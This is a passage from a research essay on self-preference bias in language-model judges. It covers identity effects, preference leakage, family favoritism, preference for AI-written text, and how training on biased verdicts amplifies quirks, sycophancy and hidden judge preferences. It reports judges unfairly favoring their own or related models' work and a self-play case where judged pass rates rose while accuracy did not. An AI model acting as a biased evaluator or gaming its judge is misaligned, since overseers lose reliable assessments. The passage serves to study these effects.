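In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed what models believed about themselves. They gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. On OpenAI's chat website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and the rival's with the unpleasant ones at least 90% of the time. Through the API, it did so 51% to 53% of the time, close to chance.

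The likely reason is that the website's system prompt tells the model that it is ChatGPT, while the API doesn't. When the researchers told GPT-4o through the API that it was ChatGPT, its preference for GPT over Gemini rose to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini, the preference fell to 0.2%, meaning that nearly all the pleasant words went to Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for Gemini over GPT changed less, from 99% under its real name to 56% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT.

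Models told they were Kingo, an invented model, favored Kingo, though they could have had no prior opinion of it. Telling models "You are not ChatGPT" did not make them prefer GPT, so mentioning a name wasn't enough to cause the preference. Telling models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the favoritism. Lehr and colleagues take this last result as evidence that the models weren't just playing a role, though a model playing ChatGPT could also fail to be neutral.

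The effect also appeared in practical decisions. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. Under its real identity, it gave 5.74 to the version powered by GPT and 5.62 to the version powered by Gemini. When it was assigned Gemini's identity, the scores were 5.60 and 5.88. Across 24 such comparisons, which also included job candidates and a medical chatbot, the models significantly favored the option tied to their assigned identity in 20. These experiments concerned names, companies and products, so they do not show that a model told it is Gemini starts to prefer Gemini's prose.

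Chae and colleagues' label experiment is closer to ordinary judging. Its labels named no model, so a famous model's reputation could not affect the scores. Six of the ten judges rated work higher when it was labeled as their own, and lower when it was labeled as another model's, than they rated the same work without a label. For all six, the penalty was larger than the bonus. Kimi K2.6, for instance, added 0.15 points to work labeled as its own and took 0.39 off work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave only the bonus, and GPT-5.5 only the penalty.

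The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals, after another model had evened out the writing style. The self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and also raised novelty and excitement scores, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points.

Labels cannot explain the bias in Ansari and colleagues' main experiment, because the researchers used none and told the judges not to guess who had written what. Adding the models' names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Perhaps the names made the judges more careful, or perhaps some judges did not know their own names. The researchers told each judge that it was an expert US physician, and Lehr and colleagues found that some models did not know which model they were unless told. Such a judge could not recognize its own work from a model's name, but it could from the label "your own selection".

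### What rewording removes

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising an answer should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. The researchers kept pairs of answers in which exactly one model was right, then had one of the two models judge the pair. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognizing it correlated strongly with preferring it (0.63).

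Another model then replaced just two words in each judge's answer with synonyms, which made the judges better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Published figures for four additional judges show the size of the change.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Overall accuracy at recognizing its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
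| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the synonyms were added and found no difference in quality, so the synonyms do not appear to have made the answers worse. The synonyms also affected a judge's verdicts more when the altered answer was its own than when both answers came from other models.

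Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition. The table only loosely supports this explanation, because Mistral Small almost never identified its own answers, yet it preferred its own wrong answer 73% of the time and its judging improved the most. Familiarity would also predict the improvement, because replacing a word the judge chose with a synonym it was less likely to choose raises the answer's perplexity for that judge in particular. Some detectors of machine-written text rely on this effect.

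In the next experiment, each judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in its own style. Self-preference rose, although it should have fallen again with no difference in style left to recognize. The judges also got better at telling which answer was theirs. Familiarity alone also fails to explain this result, since the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge.

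According to Mahbub and Feng, the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. It had originally picked the option it considered correct, and it usually reached the same conclusion as a judge. A judge may also paraphrase an argument it disagrees with less persuasively, which would have the same effect. This is hardly favoritism toward itself, because the judge would presumably prefer the same wrong answer from any source. That may be why Roytburg and colleagues' control removed most of the undeserved self-preference on these reading questions.

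Style still influenced the judges, though. When the researchers put the rival's correct option in the judge's wording and the judge's wrong option in the rival's wording, the three strongest of the five main judges became more likely to choose the correct option, even though it contradicted their own earlier choice.

This limits blinding as a remedy. A developer can easily remove names and can weaken clues of style by rewording the answers, but can't disguise an answer's claims without changing what the judge is supposed to assess. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, and a judge without such beliefs would be useless. Even light rewording can reduce accuracy. When the researchers also counted the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right, the synonym edits improved overall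 accuracy for six of nine judges but reduced it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

### What each cause would do in training

A developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts can usually avoid the effects of identity by leaving authorship out of the prompt. Those effects matter more when the conversation shows that the judge produced the work, as when a model reviews its own actions. Recognition is harder to remove, but it would raise the policy's reward only when the judge identified the policy's answer as its own.

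A judge can favor familiar text without identifying its author, and perhaps without any concept of itself. Every answer has some perplexity for the judge, whoever wrote it. A judge that prefers familiar text gives higher scores to the answers closest to what it would have written, and training makes such answers more common. Replacing the judge with another company's model would change which answers benefit, but the new judge would have familiar phrases and habits of its own. If GPT-4 does prefer answers that open with a disclaimer, a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to write disclaimers without either model recognizing the other.

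## Favor for related models and for AI writing in general

A judge that prefers familiar text should also favor answers from related models, because models from one developer often share training data and a model trained on another's answers picks up its habits. Family preference is favor for models that share a developer, a base model or training data with the judge. The judge may also favor AI writing in general. AI-favoring judgment means favoring AI-written over human-written work more than human raters do.

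### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by a stronger model, the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the teacher or a related model then grades the student. It defines preference leakage as the inflation of the student's scores due to the relation between teacher and judge. The student has copied its teacher's style, format and wording, and a related judge gives credit for them whether or not they improve the answer.

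The teacher and judge can be related in three ways. They may be the same model. One may derive from the other, either because a developer retrained the other to make it or because it was trained on the other's answers. Or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of a small base model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other on two sets of test questions. Write $W_{ij}$ for the rate at which judge $j$ picks student $i$, and $A_i$ for the average of the two judges' rates for student $i$. The preference leakage score for a pair of students is

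$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each teacher picks its own student 60% of the time and the other teacher picks that student 40% of the time, the score is 20%.

The score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on a larger base model, Qwen2.5 14B, produced the same pattern. Perhaps only Gemini favored its students, or GPT-4o and Llama share a preference that Gemini lacks. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it compares two judges only with each other.

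Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the student, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students. The score fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%, though weaker judges give noisier verdicts, which would also lower it. The researchers also trained new students on answers written by the original students, so that the new students never saw the teachers' text. The teachers still favored the new students, and the score was much higher than with the replacement judges, at 19.3% when the prompts were the same as before and 22.3% when they were new.

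The score also depended on the training method. The 23.6% score came from students trained to imitate their teachers' answers. The score was 5.2% when students learned only from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, through direct preference optimization. The lower figure is more relevant to AI-feedback training, which passes on a model's verdicts more than its text, but it comes from only one round of training. When the researchers mixed a teacher's answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no safe threshold.

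The judges did not seem to recognize the answers they favored as their own students' work. When asked to identify that work, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was 82.4% accurate. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, and the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Both results fit the familiarity account better than the recognition account.

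None of these scores shows that the favored answers were worse. To test for that, Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 disagreed with people in favor of that model 17.8 percentage points more often than in favor of the other model. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the gap, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

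### Family preference in a panel

A judge from a strong model family will often vote for that family's answers because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design to separate this effect from favoritism toward the judge's own family. On 194 prompts, a judge from each of four open-model families compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

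Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$, with a tie counting as half a vote. Since each comparison distributes one vote between two candidates, the average share is always one half, and

$$P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how well candidate $c$ does with all the judges on average, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is what judge $j$ adds or takes away. Awuni and colleagues tested whether a family $f$ gets more support from its own judge than from the other judges. The candidate is the same on both sides of this comparison, so $b_f$ cancels and, with four families, the difference is $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would give $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes the judge's favor for its family with the family's strength.

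| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favored their relatives equally, though Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair if we compare only the share of the vote each judge gave its own family. Yi's judge gave its family just under half of the vote, but the other judges gave that family much less. Overall, judges favored models from their own family by 6.7 points.

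The effect did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for answer length, broad similarity of style, or blind human verdicts. The human check is loose because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, and the judges matched their consensus 57% of the time.

Familiarity, measured by perplexity, accounted for more. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, and answers from other families about 4. A shared family raised the odds of a judge's vote by about 35% before the researchers controlled for perplexity and by about 12% afterwards, which was still statistically significant. On the log-odds scale, the effect fell by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not read this as the share that familiarity causes, because judges may find good answers easier to predict, and adding a variable to this type of model can change its coefficients for purely mathematical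 reasons. They also measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so part of the remaining 12% may be familiarity that they missed.

The 6.7-point family preference may be an underestimate. In 55.4% of cases, a judge picked a different winner when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted these cases as ties, which erased any family preference in them. Among the consistent verdicts, the preference was 21 points, but certain judges, especially Qwen, supplied a disproportionate share of these verdicts. Removing the Qwen judge also lowered the main result from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

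Precise criteria do not reliably prevent judges from favoring related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared how often judges wrongly passed work from related and unrelated models, excluding the judge's own output. The judges decided whether code would pass particular tests, which a program could check. GPT-5 wrongly passed failed code from GPT-OSS 120B, its only relative in the study, about 12 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. The two Claude judges had ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, and most of the others had ratios between 0.9 and 1.4.

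GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because the model got 97% of its verdicts right and the ratio doesn't measure how rare the errors are. Strong models' failures may also be subtler and easier to miss. In comparisons of code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio for its own failed code stayed between 7 and 15 at three of four difficulty levels, but GPT-OSS 120B's dropped from 6.0 to 1.1 on the hardest code. Difficulty could therefore explain much of the apparent favor between these two models.

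On health questions, with the majority vote of five models as the standard, some judges favored models from their own family and others disfavored them. Gemma 3 4B gave the two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 points too many on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for its general leniency. Llama and Claude judges wrongly credited models from their own families less often than unrelated models, with ratios of 0.72 to 0.91. Family preference is common in these studies, but a developer can't assume that a given judge has it.

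### AI writing against human writing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed their method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They gave models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

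For the products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from the list. For the papers, a model read everything except the abstract and wrote one of about the same length. For the films, the model received only the title and year, so its summary could differ from the human one in content as well as style. Five models then recommended a product to buy, a paper to include in a literature review or a film to purchase, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text.

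| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | People chose AI text | Models chose AI text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

Most of this does not look like self-preference. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 88% of the time. Llama 3 70B chose them 89% of the time and Mixtral 8x22B 95%, although neither had written the descriptions. One small Qwen model had almost no preference, at 53%.

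The gap between people and models is very large for products and less certain elsewhere. Six people are a small sample, and they could answer that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. In the earlier version, people picked GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. They therefore picked GPT-4's abstract in 60% of all answers, but in 65% of the answers that stated a preference. If the later percentages also count no-preference answers in the total, excluding them narrows the gap for GPT-4's abstracts from 17 points to about 12. The same correction hardly changes the result for products. Some models also often chose whichever item came first, which pulls their measured preference toward 50% and may make the gap look smaller than it is.

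The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) is a newer test, set in hiring, where applicants use models to polish their résumés and employers use models to screen them. It found that models consistently preferred résumés they had generated themselves to those by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The bias against human writing was especially large, at 68% to 88% across major commercial and open models, according to the abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). Comparing a model's own text with a person's cannot separate self-preference from a general preference for AI writing, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* detected only the general preference.

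### When people like the AI text too

Preferring AI text is not an error if the AI text is better, and people sometimes think it is better. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied this with short stories in an experiment published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. The readers then rated the story's quality and how engaging and absorbing it was.

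On average, readers rated the AI stories higher than the human ones. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), they liked the AI stories most when they wrongly believed a person had written them. Readers were therefore biased against AI authorship, even though they preferred the AI-written text. A model that rated these AI stories above the human ones would have agreed with these readers.

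The experiment is weaker evidence about AI fiction in general than its number of participants suggests. More readers make the ratings of the six stories more precise, but three stories by people and three by ChatGPT are a small sample of what each can write. Each participant also rated only one story, whereas judges often compare two.

The answer also depends on which people a researcher asks. *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026) describes a study in which writing experts preferred human stories to those of an AI given only simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing. A judge that preferred the AI's stories from before this training would have looked biased compared with the experts but not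 with many of the everyday readers.

Author labels may affect a model's preferences differently from the text itself. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) concludes that both people and AI models prefer work labeled as human-written. If that is right, a model can prefer AI prose when the author is unlabeled and still prefer whatever carries a human label. Solidarity with other AIs would then be an unlikely explanation for the first preference. The effect of labels on people is uncertain. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short fiction received average ratings of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but the differences were not statistically significant.

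Laurito and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI text is better by counting as bias only the amount by which models choose it more often than people do. They treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on the real advantage of AI prose. This is reasonable when people can see everything that matters, but research assistants may not notice which of two abstracts describes a paper more accurately. A model that read both more carefully could be right to disagree with them.

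A researcher should therefore call a preference favoritism only if the judge chooses AI text more often than do readers who are competent at the task and don't know which texts are AI-written. Both must get the same pairs, question and possible answers. The researcher must also rule out that the judge noticed a real merit the readers missed. Changing only the prose while keeping the facts constant would largely rule this out, as would planting errors in some of the texts and checking whether the judge still prefers them.

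The product experiment comes closest to this standard. Both descriptions concerned the same product, so the wording gave little reason to recommend one over the other, and the gap was too large to come from how undecided answers were handled. People also departed from an even split, favoring the human descriptions. In the paper experiment, an abstract's style may be fair evidence of how well the paper is written, and Laurito and colleagues called that result inconclusive in the earlier version of their study. Even a result that met the standard would not prove the human readers right, because people and models might both overrate smooth prose, and their agreement would hide the error.

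### Judges from other families

The usual remedies are to take the judge from an unrelated family or to average a mixed panel. Suppose judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ the score

$$s_{jc} = q_c + t_c + f_{jc}$$

where $q_c$ is the candidate's quality, $t_c$ is undeserved credit that every model gives to AI-like writing, and $f_{jc}$ is extra credit for a relative. An unrelated judge has no $f_{jc}$ to add. In a panel of four with one relative, averaging cuts this credit to a quarter, so a family preference of 6.7 points would add about 1.7 points to the result. If each of two competing candidates has one relative on the panel, the two credits roughly cancel.

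In practice, panels reduce favor but don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* tested a majority vote of five judges, each from a different model family. On code, the ratio for GPT-5's failed work fell from 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On following instructions, no judge's reduction was statistically significant. The judges' mistakes also overlapped. On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed on wrongly passing verdicts more often than chance would produce.

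The composition of a judging panel can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel in which one judge was related to one candidate with a panel balanced across the four model families, and the two panels disagreed on 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement probably comes from judges that are influenced by the order of presentation, so the researchers recommend showing every pair in both orders and reporting how often the verdict changes.

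A judge from another company may still be related to the model it evaluates, because both may have been trained on the same model's answers. Such links are hard to rule out, since most developers do not disclose which models' answers they trained on. In the preference leakage experiments, a student model two steps removed from the judge benefited almost as much as a direct student.

None of this affects $t_c$. Every judge adds it, so averaging does not reduce it, however many families are on the panel. A majority vote can amplify it. If three judges each choose the AI-written product description 89% of the time and their votes vary independently, the majority chooses it about 97% of the time. The crossed design cannot detect $t_c$ because it counts it as part of $b_c$. To measure a taste that all models share, a developer needs people to rate some of the same work, and has to decide which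 people's taste the model should learn.

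## What training does with a judge's favor

A biased judge that only ranks finished answers gets the ranking wrong. Using its verdicts in training also changes the model that writes the next answers. The argument's second premise is that training passes the judge's favor on to the model, and the third is that repeated rounds compound that favor or fail to correct it. Algebra shows when these premises would hold for an idealized form of training.

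### From reward to policy

With a penalty for moving far from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the model as it was when the round began, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The average in the second term, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Putting both terms under one average gives

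$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is another KL divergence with a minus sign in front, so it is largest when $\pi$ is proportional to the expression below it:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the model's existing distribution over answers. If two answers start equally likely and one gets $\beta$ more reward, that one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

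Real training only approximates this result because data and computation are limited, but more of both would not remove a judge's favor. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates two reasons a trained model's answers might be less varied than people's. One is error from limited data and imperfect training, which can shrink as data accumulates. The other is that the highest-scoring policy may itself be less varied than people are, which can persist no matter how much data the developer collects. A judge's favor is of the second kind because it is part of the score.

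### What cancels and what doesn't

A flat bonus for the policy's own answers cancels when all the candidates come from the policy, as it does in group relative policy optimization, because it multiplies every weight and $Z$ by the same factor. The bonus matters when the policy's answers compete with answers from humans or other models. If a policy's answer and a person's are equally good and the judge gives the policy's answer one extra unit of reward, the usual preference formula predicts the policy's answer will win 73% of the comparisons. A developer who included human answers to pull the model toward human writing would instead be training it away from those answers.

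Favor for a feature that varies among the policy's own answers does not cancel out. If a judge gives a bonus of $0.1\beta$ to answers that open with a caveat, the odds of a caveat rise by about 10.5% in one round of training.

### Ten rounds of a familiar quirk

To see what familiarity could do, assume that the reward is the answer's quality $q$ plus a term for how probable the judge finds the text:

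$$r(y)=q(y)+\lambda\log p_J(y)$$

The constant $\lambda$ measures how strongly the judge favors familiar text. This form is an assumption. The evidence that some judges prefer familiar text makes it worth considering, but does not establish it or supply a value for $\lambda$. If the judge is a copy of the original model, so that $p_J=\pi_0$, one round of training gives

$$\pi_1(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

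An exponent above 1 makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Researchers call this sharpening.

Suppose $\lambda/\beta=0.1$ and the original model has a quirk, such as a particular metaphor, that appears in 60% of its answers to some question. Answers with and without it are equally good. The odds of the quirk start at 1.5, and the first round raises them to $1.5^{1.1}$, about 1.56, so the quirk appears in 61% of answers. The effect of later rounds depends on where each one starts and whether the judge changes.

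| Training procedure | Exponent after $t$ rounds | 1 round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original, fixed judge | 1.1 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Continue from the last policy, fixed judge | $1+0.1t$ | 61% | 69% | 77% | 92% |
| Continue from the last policy, judge updated to match it | $1.1^t$ | 61% | 74% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Each round pushes the policy toward the quirk by the same amount if the judge is fixed, but by a growing amount if the judge is updated, because the quirk becomes more familiar to the judge as the policy uses it more. Restarting from the original model while still updating the judge also leaves the quirk at 61%, since the exponent cannot exceed $1/(1-0.1)$, or about 1.11.

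The example assumes that answers with the quirk are as varied as answers without it. A judge's familiarity depends on the exact text, and a common habit can appear in many different texts. If the quirky answers came in three times as many versions as the plain ones, each quirky version would be half as likely as a plain one, and the first round would reduce the quirk from 60% to about 58%. A judge that prefers familiar text favors stock phrases more reliably than common opinions or character traits.

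A loss of quality can also reverse the growth. Suppose the quirk lowers an answer's quality by $\delta$, and let $L$ be the logarithm of the quirk's odds. With an updated judge, each round changes $L$ by $(\lambda L-\delta)/\beta$, so the quirk spreads if $L$ is greater than $\delta/\lambda$ and dies out if it is smaller. When the quirk's probability is 60%, $L$ is about 0.41, so the quirk spreads only if it lowers quality by less than $0.41\lambda$. Repeated rounds therefore do not always compound a judge's favor, and the quirks most likely to survive are the ones the judge penalizes only slightly.

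In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for the two changes that might drive such a loop. They had models from each post-training stage of two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. The writing did become more familiar. Measured by a model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per word fragment after training, and Zephyr's became 24% to 25% less surprising. Each family's stories also became more familiar to its own final model at each stage, except the last stage of OLMo-2, which was about level with the one before.

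When asked which story was better, no trained judge showed a preference for the more predictable story that was even one percentage point stronger than its untrained version's. The data do not rule out an increase of about 5 points where the stories differed most in predictability. Post-training does not seem to raise $\lambda$ much, at least in these 7-billion-parameter models. But the updated-judge case requires only a constant $\lambda$ and a judge that finds the policy's new habits familiar. The researchers gave no judge stories from its own model family, so they did not test whether judges reward those habits.

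Replacing the judge with people might not bring $\lambda$ to zero either. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Zhang and colleagues, who trace some of the narrowing of models' writing to human preference data, in which people also favor familiar text.

### When sharpening is the goal

Some researchers regard this process as the reason that self-rewarding works. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. In the notation above, the quality term is gone, $\lambda$ is 1, and the judge changes with the policy. They measure how unsure a model is with

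$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's single most likely answer to prompt $x$. A model that always gives its top answer has a $\kappa$ of 1. If the 60% in the example belonged to one exact answer, $\kappa$ would be 1.67 at the start and about 1.35 after ten rounds with an updated judge.

Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when the starting model is too unsure. In the worst case, the new model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts that is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the starting value and $n$ is the number of training examples. With more rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ decays exponentially. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the model keeps some minimum confidence in its top answer and a clear gap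 between that answer and the runner-up. They conclude that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself, and that it can then learn efficiently.

This theorem is about confidence, and it defines success without regard to whether the top answer is good. Raising every probability to the same power preserves their order, so under the exact update the original model's most likely answer stays the most likely, and the model only becomes more confident in it. Sharpening therefore helps where a model's most likely answer is better than its typical one, as may often be true in mathematics, and entrenches mistakes where it isn't. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a self-play experiment on school mathematics in which a model's pass rate under its own judging rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

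An updated judge can also do better than a fixed one. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which a solver and its judge improve together. It outperformed a version with a fixed judge and was still improving after ten rounds, by which point it had gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks without them. Two earlier self-play systems peaked at the second round. J-Zero's judge trains on pairs of answers chosen to teach it differences in quality, and some pairs include answers beyond what the solver can produce in one attempt. This training improves the judge's estimate of $q$, which can outweigh any growth in familiarity.

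Sharpening by itself is also poor evidence that a judge is biased. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models rewarded only for correct answers showed the same early sharpening as models trained on a judge's verdicts. Researchers need a comparison like this one before they attribute sharpening to the judge.

### Which habits grow

The formula also predicts which habits a given reward will strengthen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer with the habit and 0 for one without it. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty here, so the equations below translate theirs.) Training changes the habit's frequency by

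$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the habit's original frequency, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without it. The covariance is positive when answers with the habit tend to have high reward weights. It does not matter why they score well, so a habit that merely accompanies good answers will grow with them.

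When the penalty for leaving the reference is large, the change is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward, divided by $\beta$. In the numerical example this is $0.24\times0.0405$, the roughly one percentage point that the quirk gained in the first round. A habit found in 5% of answers would gain about a fifth as much from the same reward advantage, and one that never appears would gain nothing. Under stronger training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can make $m_1$ larger than $m_0$ even if agreeable answers score worse on average.

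Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers per prompt, agreement with the user became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

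They trace the problem to human raters and suggest that their analysis supports feedback from models or explicit rules. Such feedback might avoid people's biases, but the theorem applies to any reward. Training on feedback from a judge that likes caveats would produce more caveats, just as training on feedback from raters who like being agreed with produces more agreement.

The analysis also yields a remedy. Subtracting $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every answer with the habit, whenever that number is positive, stops the habit from growing and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. Shapira and colleagues prove this but do not test it. The remedy requires a reliable detector for the habit, and people won't build one for a habit they haven't noticed.

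The reward need not contain any visible trace of the judge's preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a judge that it loved a certain animal, or trained it to love one. The judge then scored lists of invented syllables or numbers that could not include the animal's name. It was a copy of the student model that wrote the lists, either a 1-billion-parameter Llama or a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave each list, which is the familiarity term alone. They compared each student with an otherwise identical student whose judge preferred another animal, to cancel out anything the two judges had in common.

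Students showed a statistically significant shift in preference toward their judge's animal in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. The effects were small, with a typical one changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers sampled students' answers in twelve combinations. The answers changed in only two, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

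Kim and Choi then removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, which made up a few percent of the reward's variance. In both combinations where they tried this, training still moved the model as far as before, but the effect on preferences disappeared. This is good evidence that the judge's hidden preference caused the effect.

The experiment was also close to the self-rewarding case because, apart from the animal preference, the judge's scores almost perfectly matched the student's own probabilities, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00, and they sharpened the student's output. When the judge came from the other model family or was a larger model, no combination showed a significant effect. These judges' preferences still affected their scores, but on different lists, where they did not push the student in a consistent direction.

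Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations had shifted significantly, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. So training can pass on a judge's disposition through scores alone, but not reliably. In practice, judges usually write a verdict or grade against a rubric, and Kim and Choi did not test whether these judgments transmit a hidden preference as effectively as raw probabilities do.

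### Does a trait snowball?

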